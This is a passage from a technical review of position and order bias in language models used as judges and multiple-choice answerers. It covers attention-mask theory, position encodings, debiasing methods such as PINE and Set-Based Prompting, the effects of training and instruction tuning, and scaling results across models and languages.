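Tracing influence backwards through the layers makes the proof easier to follow. Each step leads from a token to itself or to an earlier one. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every step has some chance of reaching the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so influence that reaches it stays there.

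The theorem needs two assumptions. The matrices that produce the queries and keys must stay bounded across layers, or some attention weights could approach zero. The combined effect of the value matrices must also stay bounded, so that the states do not grow without limit. A more important restriction is that the network consists of attention alone, with one head per layer.

The first token of a judge's prompt is usually part of the instructions or a marker for the start of the text, so neither response benefits directly from this convergence. But the earlier response can have an advantage over the later one as both lose influence. In the three-token example, token 2 has the same share as token 3 after one layer but nearly five times as much after three layers.

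Wu and colleagues connect their theorem to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Chowdhury reports a common explanation, that models learn to put spare attention there because the weights have to add up to one. Wu and colleagues point instead to the mask. Their theory still predicts convergence on the first token of the whole text when each token can see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, and earlier experiments found the sink there. If the first few tokens can all see one another, the theory predicts that they share the influence, and experiments found sinks on all of them.

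The mask cannot fully explain attention sinks, though. In the three-token example, influence can accumulate on the first token even though every layer weights the visible tokens equally. A sink receives extra weight within a single layer, so that extra weight must come from something else, such as training.

### How position encoding favours nearby tokens

Most current open models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their rotations matters, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

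If two arrows of length 1, at positions i and j, point the same way before rotation, their dot product afterwards is cos((i − j)θ), where θ is the rotation per token. For the slowest pairs, which rotate by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, this product is still 0.995 when the tokens are 1,000 places apart and falls to 0.54 at 10,000. Other pairs rotate much faster. Wu and colleagues show that the slow pairs weaken attention to distant tokens, assuming that the query and key are nearly aligned before rotation.

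Another encoding, ALiBi, simply subtracts m(i − j) from each score, so attention falls exponentially with distance. Over many layers, this competes with the mask. A distant token loses weight in each layer, but it can reach the last token by many more routes through the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is about

t/(eᵐ − 1)

places before the last one. With m = 0.8 and t = 30, that is 24 places back. Halving m moves it to 61 places back, and adding layers also moves it towards the start.

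They tested these predictions on small attention-only networks that had to find the right item in a list of eight. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks favoured them more strongly. Both encodings reduced this preference, ALiBi more than RoPE. The U-shaped pattern known as "lost in the middle" appeared only when the right item had been first or last in the training lists. The preferred positions therefore depended on both the training data and the architecture.

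### Adding the residual connections

Large models do not in fact put all their influence on the first token. One reason is that each layer adds its output to the token's existing state instead of replacing it, through what is known as a residual connection. If every layer keeps half of the old state and takes the other half from uniform attention, the three-token example changes as follows:

| Layers | Attention only: shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Half old state, half attention: shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
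|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |

After two or three layers the middle token has the least influence. The first token still wins eventually, only more slowly.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let the mixture vary from layer to layer, with λₜ as the share that comes from attention in layer t. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, they prove that influence converges on the first token if the sum of the λₜ is infinite. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence at any depth. They also prove that stronger residual connections shift influence towards recent tokens, as do position encodings that favour nearby ones.

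To check this, they measured how much a small change to each token affects the next-token prediction in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They then calculated how far, on average, influence would have to move along the text to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a share of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance averaged 0.62 when the theory included only attention, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half mixture and 0.09 with mixtures measured in each model. The prediction used no information about content for the models with ALiBi, but it used the trained models' own attention for those with RoPE, so the close fit does not show how much of the effect comes from the architecture and how much from training.

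Chowdhury made that separation by testing models before training. A 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights already had a U-shaped profile over 2,048 tokens. Removing RoPE hardly changed it, because the random queries and keys have no alignment for a rotation to disturb. The trained version kept the broad shape but had sharp peaks where one document ended and the next began. Chowdhury concludes that people who try to fix the problem by changing the position encoding misunderstand it. This conclusion goes too far, because an encoding that has little effect in a model with random weights can still matter once the model has learned to use it.

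In Chowdhury's theoretical curve, the residual connections give extra influence only to the final token. Across the other tokens, influence falls or stays level from the start of the prompt to the end. A judge's prompt usually ends with a request for a verdict or a formatting marker, so the second response gets none of the extra influence. The untrained architecture therefore favours the first of two whole responses. An advantage for the second would have to come from the position encoding or from training. Chowdhury finds that training spreads the final token's influence to earlier tokens.

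Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, are more cautious about what architecture can guarantee. In their analysis, the causal mask can increase the influence of early positions, and residual connections can preserve an existing bias towards late ones. Neither forces a U-shape by itself, and the result also depends on the weights, the data and how the model reads out its answer.

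### From influence to choice

These theories describe where the information in the final state comes from, but not what the model chooses. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work, and Chowdhury warns that influence does not directly measure how well a model retrieves information.

When a judge compares two responses, having more influence on the result could even put a response at a disadvantage. If the judge scores each response by multiplying its quality by a weight, with 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, then the first wins by 0.6 to 0.4 when both have a quality of +1, but the second wins by −0.4 to −0.6 when both have a quality of −1. This could explain why the favoured place in *Fragile preferences* changed with the quality of the options.

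The direction of the bias is harder to explain by architecture alone. A model's mask, encoding and number of layers are the same in every task, but the position biases of Phi-4 and Llama 4 Scout differed greatly between benchmarks.

The Qwen1.5 models that Wang and colleagues tested as judges also favour different positions, although they all use a causal mask and RoPE. On RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 29.5% of the time when the better response came first and 76.6% when it came second, so it strongly favoured second place. The 110-billion-parameter model scored 87.2% and 75.7%, which suggests it favoured first place. This fits the prediction that deeper networks favour earlier tokens, but larger models also differ in what they have learned.

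### PINE: letting both responses see each other

Researchers can test these explanations by changing the mask or the encoding in a trained model. PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, makes a judge's output independent of the order of the responses without any further training:

1. Tokens in each response can attend to every token in the other response. Within a response, they still see only earlier tokens.
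2. When the model processes one response, PINE numbers the positions as if that response came last.
3. For the text after the responses, including the verdict, PINE computes how much attention each response would get without position encoding, averaged over its length.
4. It gives the response with the higher score the position nearer to the current token.
5. It repeats this in every attention head of every layer, and for every new token.

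With more than two items, step 3 also determines how the items are arranged when the model processes one of them. The model still favours certain positions, but which response occupies them now depends on content. This can introduce other biases. In pilot tests, summing the attention instead of averaging it replaced the position bias with a bias related to length.

The table shows accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, in percent. The third column is the average of the first two.

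| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Average of both orders | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
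| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled run and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But a shuffled run should score close to the average of the two orders, and several of these score far below it. For Llama 3 8B, the shuffled run is nearly 8 points below the average, too large a gap for an unlucky shuffle to explain. Measured against the average instead, PINE improves that model's score by only 0.2 points. Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 110B and Qwen2.5 72B still gain 3.5 to 6.5 points, while Qwen1.5 72B loses about 7.

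PINE also has drawbacks. Accuracy fell for most models on the parts of RewardBench that cover difficult chat and safety. Some judges answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses, or gave their verdict in the wrong format. PINE was also slow, though its code was not optimised for speed. Judging a pair took about twice as long as normal, roughly the same as running both orders, and answering questions from 20 documents took about eight times as long.

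PINE removes every route by which order can matter, so its perfect consistency does not show which position the causal mask favours. A simpler test in the same paper gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues prevented the second response from attending to the first but left the position encoding alone. Llama 3 8B had scored 14 points higher on reasoning pairs when the better response came first. With the attention blocked, it scored 23 points higher when the better response came second. So in this model, letting the second response attend to the first pushed the verdict towards the first.

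In Qwen1.5 7B, by contrast, the advantage for first place grew from 8 points to 17 when the attention was blocked. Wang and colleagues propose that causal attention generally favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text. Their Llama result supports this, but the Qwen result does not.

### Set-Based Prompting: keeping the options apart

McIlroy-Young and colleagues remove order in the opposite way, with a method called Set-Based Prompting. No option can attend to any other, and the position numbers restart at the same value for each option. The text after the options can attend to all of them. They prove that rearranging the options therefore cannot change the model's output. They also drop the letters A, B, C and D, which would bring back an order, and put each option in quotation marks.

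They tested Set-Based Prompting on models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, they compared its accuracy with a range set by two ordinary orders, from the share of questions a model got right in both to the share it got right in at least one. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct fell outside this range. When they ran selected models on MMLU in all 24 orders, Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical order for Llama 2, but only as well as the worst order for Llama 3.

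They also tried each half of the method separately on 20 MMLU subjects. Changing only the mask reduced the difference between the normal and reversed orders much more than changing only the position numbers, although the size of the effect varied between models. This suggests that the mask matters more in multiple choice. MMLU options are usually short, so reordering them changes distances by only a few tokens. Position encoding could matter more when a judge compares two long responses.

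Set-Based Prompting needs slightly less computation than normal prompting because the model skips the attention between options. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls partly because of this reduced computation, and partly because the model processes each option without information about the others and never saw the input format in training. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained a model on this format, which improved accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests.

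Training may not make up for the missing information when the task is to compare items. Wang and colleagues tested an older method that, like Set-Based Prompting, isolates the items and gives them the same position numbers. Llama 3 8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning pairs with this method and 73.4% with PINE.

### Changing one number in the hidden state

The mask can also affect attention indirectly, by leaving information about position in a token's internal (hidden) state. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Mistral 7B in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. The model had to find the value paired with a given key in a list of 50 pairs of random strings. In some early layers, they blocked attention from the correct pair's tokens to almost everything before them, as if the pair came at the start of the list.

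The model's later layers then paid more attention to that pair, and accuracy rose wherever the pair was. Yu and colleagues had not changed the mask or the position encoding in those later layers, so the hidden states must have carried the effect. Giving the pair the first pair's position numbers did not help, and it lowered accuracy when the pair was near the end.

A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers. Yu and colleagues found entries, which they call channels, whose average value rises or falls steadily along the text. In Mistral 7B, subtracting 0.3 from channel 213 for one pair made the model attend more to that pair than to the first pair listed, even when the altered pair was irrelevant to the question. Changing this channel can therefore raise attention regardless of content.

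The correction multiplies one such channel by a factor below 1, often zero, when calculating the last token's attention in the middle layers. In Vicuna 7B, a factor above 1 moved attention towards the start of the list and a negative factor moved it towards the end. This is good evidence that the channel helps control how the model distributes its attention.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. Averaged over five positions in a longer list, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 97.5% for Gemma 7B and from 55.6% to 63.8% for Llama 2 7B, but fell from 71.0% to 53.9% for Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy also fell by 14 points when the correct pair came first. Scores on MMLU hardly changed. Running 500 questions took 32 minutes instead of 22 with prompts of about 10,000 tokens, and 15 minutes instead of 14 with prompts a third as long.

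Finding the channel takes about ten minutes and 100 examples for each model. Scaling the channel does not guarantee the same answer in every order, as PINE and Set-Based Prompting do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do little for newer models such as Qwen2.5, which already score almost perfectly on retrieval tests of this kind. They did not test it on judges, for which both responses are relevant and rarely hard to find.

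## What training adds, and the effect of instruction tuning

A model's architecture can make it favour options in certain positions, but it can't explain why the model prefers a particular letter. Before training, A and D are two numbers in the vocabulary, and the causal mask and position encoding treat them the same way. Architecture alone also doesn't easily explain why models of similar design favour different positions. Any explanation must therefore include training, whether the pretraining that produces a base model or the instruction tuning that follows.

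### Letter frequencies in the training text

Training text contains many quizzes with answer keys. If C is correct more often than A in those keys, a model that has learned to predict them should lean towards C. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of C against A = ln(frequency of C / frequency of A) + evidence from the question

If C is correct 30% of the time and A 20%, the first term is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. This rarely matters when the model knows the answer. But a model that has no evidence either way and always gives its most probable answer would choose C over A every time. A small imbalance in the data could therefore cause a large bias on hard questions.

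In this simple form, the hypothesis predicts that models trained on the same text will favour the same letter. Zheng and colleagues found no such pattern among the different sizes of Llama or of Llama 2. A single model's preference was fairly similar across subjects, as a learned habit would be, but worked examples could change it. Llama-30B avoided C with no examples and favoured it with five. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from an interaction between the content and order of the training data, model size and the training settings.

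Similar evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the training data are known. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, trained two Llama 2 models on the same MMLU questions and then moved the correct answers in the test set. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.7% with every correct answer at A and 45.6% with every one at B. The 13-billion-parameter model was more accurate at B, scoring 64.6% there and 54.8% at A.

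How evenly the correct answers are spread across the letters may still affect the size of the bias. Moving the answers changed accuracy by an average of 7.7 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. When Xue and colleagues trained and tested the models on CommonsenseQA, the changes were 1.3 and 2.8 points. They suspect the changes were smaller because CommonsenseQA's training set has a more even spread. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so training on a rebalanced version of the same questions would be a better test.

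Training data can teach a model to prefer a position in the same way. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that scores options without writing text, quotes a warning about this from training software. By default, the software keeps each question's options in their original order, so the model can learn where correct answers tend to be.

Questions written by models could add to the imbalance. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Llama models tend to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them put it at D too rarely. A developer who trains on such questions without shuffling the options would pass these habits on. The habits partly match how related models answer when the question is hidden. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose A and DeepSeek V4 Pro most often chose B, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had hardly any preference.

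### Matching an answer to its letter

A model can identify the correct answer and still give the wrong letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses a prompt that states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink beside the letters A to D. The model has to select yellow and then find the letter beside it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also describes answering multiple-choice questions as a two-stage computation.

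Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the ability to tie a letter to its option symbol binding. They measured it by the proportion of plurality agreement (PPA), which they computed for each question and then averaged:

PPA = (orders that produce the most frequent answer) / (all possible orders)

A model that always answers A to four-option questions scores 25%, the lowest possible score, because each option is in position A in a quarter of the orders. A model that chooses at random scores higher, about 35% on average, because one option usually gets more than a quarter of the answers by chance.

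On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%, which suggests that it mostly stuck to one letter. GPT-3 did better. Two models that OpenAI had tuned from GPT-3 scored about twice as high as GPT-3 itself. These were InstructGPT, tuned to follow instructions, and Codex, tuned to write code. Robinson and colleagues then compared accuracy in the cloze and lettered formats on the full set of 500 questions, with five worked examples:

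| Model | Best cloze score | Score with letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

InstructGPT scored only one point higher than GPT-3 in the cloze format but 36 points higher with letters. Tuning had apparently taught it more about using the letters and comparing the options than about science. But tuning didn't help every model. A smaller InstructGPT stayed close to 25% on PPA, as did CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 tuned on code.

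*CodeReviewQA* (2025), a code review benchmark, uses PPA to select models whose letters are a reliable guide to their answers. However, a low PPA score can reflect either weak symbol binding or a model's tendency to choose a particular letter or position when it can't work out the answer. Questions like the one about corn avoid this problem because the prompt supplies the answer.

The same weakness affects Xue and colleagues' main argument, that poor symbol binding causes selection bias. They trained models to write either an option's letter alone or the letter with the option's text. Switching between the two formats moved PPA and the bias in opposite directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. But both measures depend on how much answers change when the options move, so they would tend to move in opposite directions whatever the cause.

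Their training method, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), has three steps:

1. Train the model to write the correct letter and the text of its option, with extra weight on the letter.
2. Create a false answer by pairing the text of a wrong option with a random letter.
3. Continue training, raising the probability of the correct answer and pushing the probability of the false one below a fixed threshold.

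PIF reduced the average effect of moving the answers on MMLU, from 7.7 to 2.7 points in the smaller model and from 3.8 to 3.0 in the larger one. The first step alone brought these figures down to 3.0 and 3.1. PPA rose only slightly, from 78.9% to 80.8% and from 80.5% to 81.0%. The training therefore spread the models' mistakes more evenly over the letters without making their answers to individual questions much more consistent.

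### Where the bias appears inside the model

If training produces the bias, it must be stored somewhere in the weights. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) looked for it in GPT-2, using questions whose correct answer was never A. GPT-2 Large chose A at least 97% of the time on each of the five datasets, while GPT-2 Small chose it 32% to 63% of the time.

The feed-forward part of each layer adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to a token's internal state, and each vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. Li and Gao found a few vectors, mostly in the later layers, that strongly favoured A over the correct letter. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but too weakly to offset the earlier layers.

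The vector they found most often in GPT-2 Medium also promotes "a", "an", "another", "the" and "some". This suggests a different version of the frequency hypothesis, in which the model may produce "A" partly because it is a very common English word, much as GPT-3 preferred the label "book" to "artist". This doesn't explain why many later models favour B, C or D.

Li and Gao report large gains in accuracy after altering these vectors, but the correct answer was never at A in their test, so anything that suppresses A helps. On their two-option questions, suppressing A guarantees the right answer. In another experiment, they swapped the model's attention to option A with its attention to the correct option. This requires knowing the correct answer, so it can help to explain the bias but can't be used to correct it.

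Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied three newer instruction-tuned models in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*. They shuffled the options of each question and compared the model's internal states in the orders it got wrong with those in the orders it got right. They averaged the difference over 32 questions to get a "bias vector". They then found the entries of the internal state through which this vector most affected the output, and cut the connections from those entries to the logits.

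They measured the bias by the relative standard deviation (RSD), which is the standard deviation of a model's accuracies on questions grouped by correct letter, divided by the mean of those accuracies. On ARC, a set of school science questions, pruning lowered RSD from 0.56 to 0.43 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.46 to 0.35 in Bloomz, but RSD stayed at 0.16 in Mistral 7B. The pruned connections evidently contributed to the bias in Llama 3 8B and Bloomz, though most of it remained after pruning.

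Choi and colleagues located the bias in the final layers because the bias vector was longest there. But internal states generally grow in size from layer to layer, so a difference between two of them would tend to grow too.

Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, also found the bias in the middle and later layers, this time in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The models had to choose the better investment between two companies, drawn from a set of 18 in technology and media. Dimino and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and identified five heads in each of the two smaller models and 13 in the largest that contributed to the bias in both of the study's prompt wordings.

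These heads may not be where the bias begins. A model has to combine information about both companies before it can prefer one, so any preference, biased or not, should be clearest in the later layers. The bias can also vary greatly with the prompt, even when the weights are the same. When Dimino and colleagues asked the 14-billion-parameter model about growth prospects, listing a company first made almost no difference to its probability. When they told the model that it was a conservative investment adviser, being listed first lowered a company's probability by about 49 percentage points. They did not test the base models, so their results can't show whether instruction tuning created the heads' behaviour.

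### Position effects from recall tasks

Training could also produce a preference for certain places without any imbalance in answer keys. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model from random weights on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Each task began with a list of 64 random nouns:

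- In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order.
- In running span, it had to repeat only the last few words, between one and seven of them.
- In the combined task, it had to do both.

Models trained on free recall tended to start with the first words on the list, although their training answers were in random order. Models trained on running span remembered the latest words best. After training on the combined task, the GPT-2 models showed the "lost in the middle" pattern, recalling words from either end of the list best. Training models to fill gaps in a sequence of symbols, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, gave similar results.

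The recency effect follows from a task that rewards remembering recent words. The primacy effect is harder to explain, because free recall gives every word equal importance. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to processing text from left to right. An older type of network that reads one word at a time, without a transformer's attention layers, also started recall with the first words. T5, whose encoder lets every word attend to every other, was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. Disrupting the layers with strong attention sinks damaged free recall, most of all for the first word, but had no significant effect on running span.

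This agrees with the results from Wu and colleagues' small networks, where the favoured positions also depended on both the mask and the training data. Salvatore and colleagues go further and call the U-shaped pattern an optimal adaptation to the two tasks. Their own Llama model casts doubt on this, since it learned the combined task almost perfectly with hardly any dip in the middle. The experiments show how training can make some positions easier to recall, but a judge chooses between two responses that are both in view, and it could recall both perfectly and still prefer the first.

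### Base models and their tuned versions

The best way to see what instruction tuning adds is to compare a base model with its own tuned version. The tests by Zheng and colleagues include five such pairs. These are the RStd values before and after tuning, in percentage points, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 → 13.5 | 27.4 → 12.4 | 28.4 → 15.2 |
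| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 → 14.3 | 6.0 → 13.7 | 10.2 → 9.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 → 12.8 | 2.3 → 8.2 | 7.3 → 3.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 24.2 → 28.7 | 29.2 → 23.4 | 29.9 → 25.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 6.7 → 12.4 | 6.8 → 11.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |

Tuning raised the bias in four of five pairs on MMLU and in three of five on ARC, but lowered it in all five on CommonsenseQA. The Falcon 7B results mean little, because that model's accuracy on MMLU was no better than guessing before or after tuning.

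Tuning usually reduced bias when the base model was strongly biased and increased it otherwise. Including the same tests with five worked examples, there are 30 comparisons. In 13 of them the base model's RStd was above 10, and tuning lowered it in all but three, which all involved Falcon 7B. In the other 17 the base model was less biased, and tuning raised its RStd in 14. This is partly because a high value has more room to fall. But tuning also seems to have helped models that could not yet handle the format, while adding a bias to those that could.

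The results for Llama 2 7B fit this account. Without examples, the chat version was 10 points more accurate than the base model on MMLU (45.8% against 35.8%). After Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over four rotations of the options, the gap fell to less than 3 points (49.3% against 46.6%). Most of the chat model's advantage therefore came from being less affected by the options' letters and positions. Five worked examples had a similar effect on the base model, lowering its RStd to 12.6, close to the chat version's 11.1.

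For Llama 2 70B, tuning roughly tripled the bias and lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 59.4%. The same averaging barely changed that difference in accuracy, so the added bias did not cause the chat model's lower accuracy.

Alzahrani and colleagues found a higher RStd after tuning in all four of their model pairs. With the options shuffled, it rose from 13.2 to 27.7 for Llama 2 7B, from 22.7 to 26.7 for Llama 2 13B, from 9.1 to 13.4 for Llama 2 70B, and from 9.8 to 16.7 for Mistral 7B. The tuned versions were also more biased with the options in their original order. But this test used only about 300 difficult questions, and chance could account for the smaller differences. The results for Llama 2 7B also contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, who used all of MMLU and found that tuning reduced the model's bias.

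### Prompt format and scoring

These comparisons may be unfair to tuned models. Developers train chat models on dialogues with special markers for each speaker, but Zheng and colleagues gave every open model the same plain prompt and scored it by the probabilities it gave to the option letters. Those probabilities may poorly predict the answer a chat model would write, for example if it normally begins its reply with a phrase like "The correct answer is".

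When Choi and colleagues scored the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B by its letter probabilities, its RSD on ARC was 0.56 and its accuracy was 52.3%. When they treated it like a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden, its RSD was 0.09 and its accuracy was 65.7%. Most of its apparent bias had therefore come from the scoring method. This was not true of the other two models, since RSD fell only slightly for Mistral and rose from 0.46 to 0.70 for Bloomz.

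The added bias also depends on whether the model has to answer with a letter. Tuning raised the bias of Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B when the options had letters. But when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and scored the text of each option, tuning lowered RStd on MMLU from 9.6 to 2.9 for Llama 2 13B and from 6.1 to 4.8 for Falcon 40B. It still raised RStd for Llama 2 70B, though only from 4.9 to 7.0. Tuning therefore seems to have changed how these models used letters more than how they responded to the position of an option.

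The pairs all date from 2023 or early 2024, and tuning does not always leave a model with a strong bias. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The accuracies of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by no more than two percentage points. Without their base models, however, we cannot tell whether tuning reduced a bias or never added one.

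### Imitation and preference training

The two parts of instruction tuning, imitation and preference training, could have different effects. Comparing the Vicuna models with Llama 2 Chat is a rough way to separate them. Vicuna's developers tuned Llama and Llama 2 only on example conversations, while Meta also trained Llama 2 Chat on human preferences.

When Zheng and colleagues tested models without worked examples, Vicuna had a lower RStd than its base model in 13 of 15 comparisons, and its RStd was less than one point higher in the other two. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, RStd was 7.5 for the base model, 8.2 for Vicuna and 14.3 for Llama 2 Chat. Vicuna was less biased than Llama 2 Chat in 11 of 12 comparisons, some of which used worked examples.

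Preference training might explain the difference between Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, but the two models also learned from different conversations. The instruction-tuned Falcon 40B became more biased on MMLU and ARC even though its developers fine-tuned it only on example dialogues. The content of the examples may therefore matter as much as the type of training.

Training a model specifically to compare responses does not remove the problem either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a model trained as a judge, on pairs of responses to detailed instructions. RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time with the responses in one order and 29.6% in another. A judge trained with the responses in random order was much more stable, but the two judges differed in other ways too.

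A cleaner test would follow one model through its training, and the released versions of Olmo 3 make this possible. Researchers would need to read the answers from the generated text as well as from the letter probabilities. Otherwise, a change in how the model begins its reply could look like a change in its bias.

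## Does the bias shrink with scale and reasoning?

Most comparisons of base models with their tuned versions use models from 2023 or early 2024. Models have since grown much larger, and the leading ones now usually reason before they answer. In October 2026, Li and colleagues concluded that these changes have largely removed position bias. They found a clear bias in small models and in languages other than English, much less in large models, and almost none in reasoning models. In the same month, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues reported in *Tampered ML* that leading reasoning models are still highly sensitive to order when they judge the design of experiments.

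If the optimistic conclusion is right, people who use a leading model no longer need to correct for order. The argument for it has four premises:

1. On the same test, larger models show smaller order effects.
2. Their size is the cause.
3. The result carries over to harder tasks.
4. Reasoning removes the effect that remains.

### Eight models on MMLU

Li and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, two DeepSeek models with 685 billion and 1.6 trillion, and GPT-5.2, whose size is not public. They ran the roughly 14,000 MMLU questions once for each position of the correct answer. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step, with no worked examples or with five. Built-in reasoning modes were off. These are the gaps between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points:

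| Model | No examples, direct answer | No examples, step by step | Five examples, direct answer | Five examples, step by step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
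| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

The smallest model had the largest gaps. With five examples, its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. Above 8 billion parameters, the link between size and gap is much weaker. When the models answered directly without examples, the gap was 12.1 points for the 235-billion-parameter model and 7.8 for the 32-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-V4 is 200 times the size of Qwen3-8B but had a slightly larger gap. With five step-by-step examples, GPT-5.2 had the largest gap of all eight models. Each accuracy was measured on enough questions that chance would add less than a point to any of these gaps.

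The worked examples, whose correct answers may be unevenly spread across the letters, probably caused some of these gaps. When the models answered directly, adding the examples greatly increased the gap for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2.

### Other languages and longer prompts

The exceptions are larger outside English. Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test without examples on translated versions of MMLU, using 1,425 questions in each language:

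| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
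| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points, larger than that of the smallest Qwen3 model. Averaged over the four translated tests, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B both had a gap of 9.2 points. Qwen3-32B was steady in every language except Arabic, where its gap was nearly 30 points. A gap that appears in only one language may come from that language's prompts rather than a general weakness of the model. But a user who had tested GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-32B only in English would not have found it. DeepSeek-V4 best supports the view that the bias shrinks, with no gap above 3.4 points in any of the five languages.

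Li and colleagues also updated the "lost in the middle" test. They placed the one document that answered a question among 19 others, at five different positions in the prompt, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The gap between positions averaged 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.1 for both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did best when the document came at the beginning or the end, but the gaps were far smaller than the drop of over 20 points that Li and colleagues cite for GPT-3.5.

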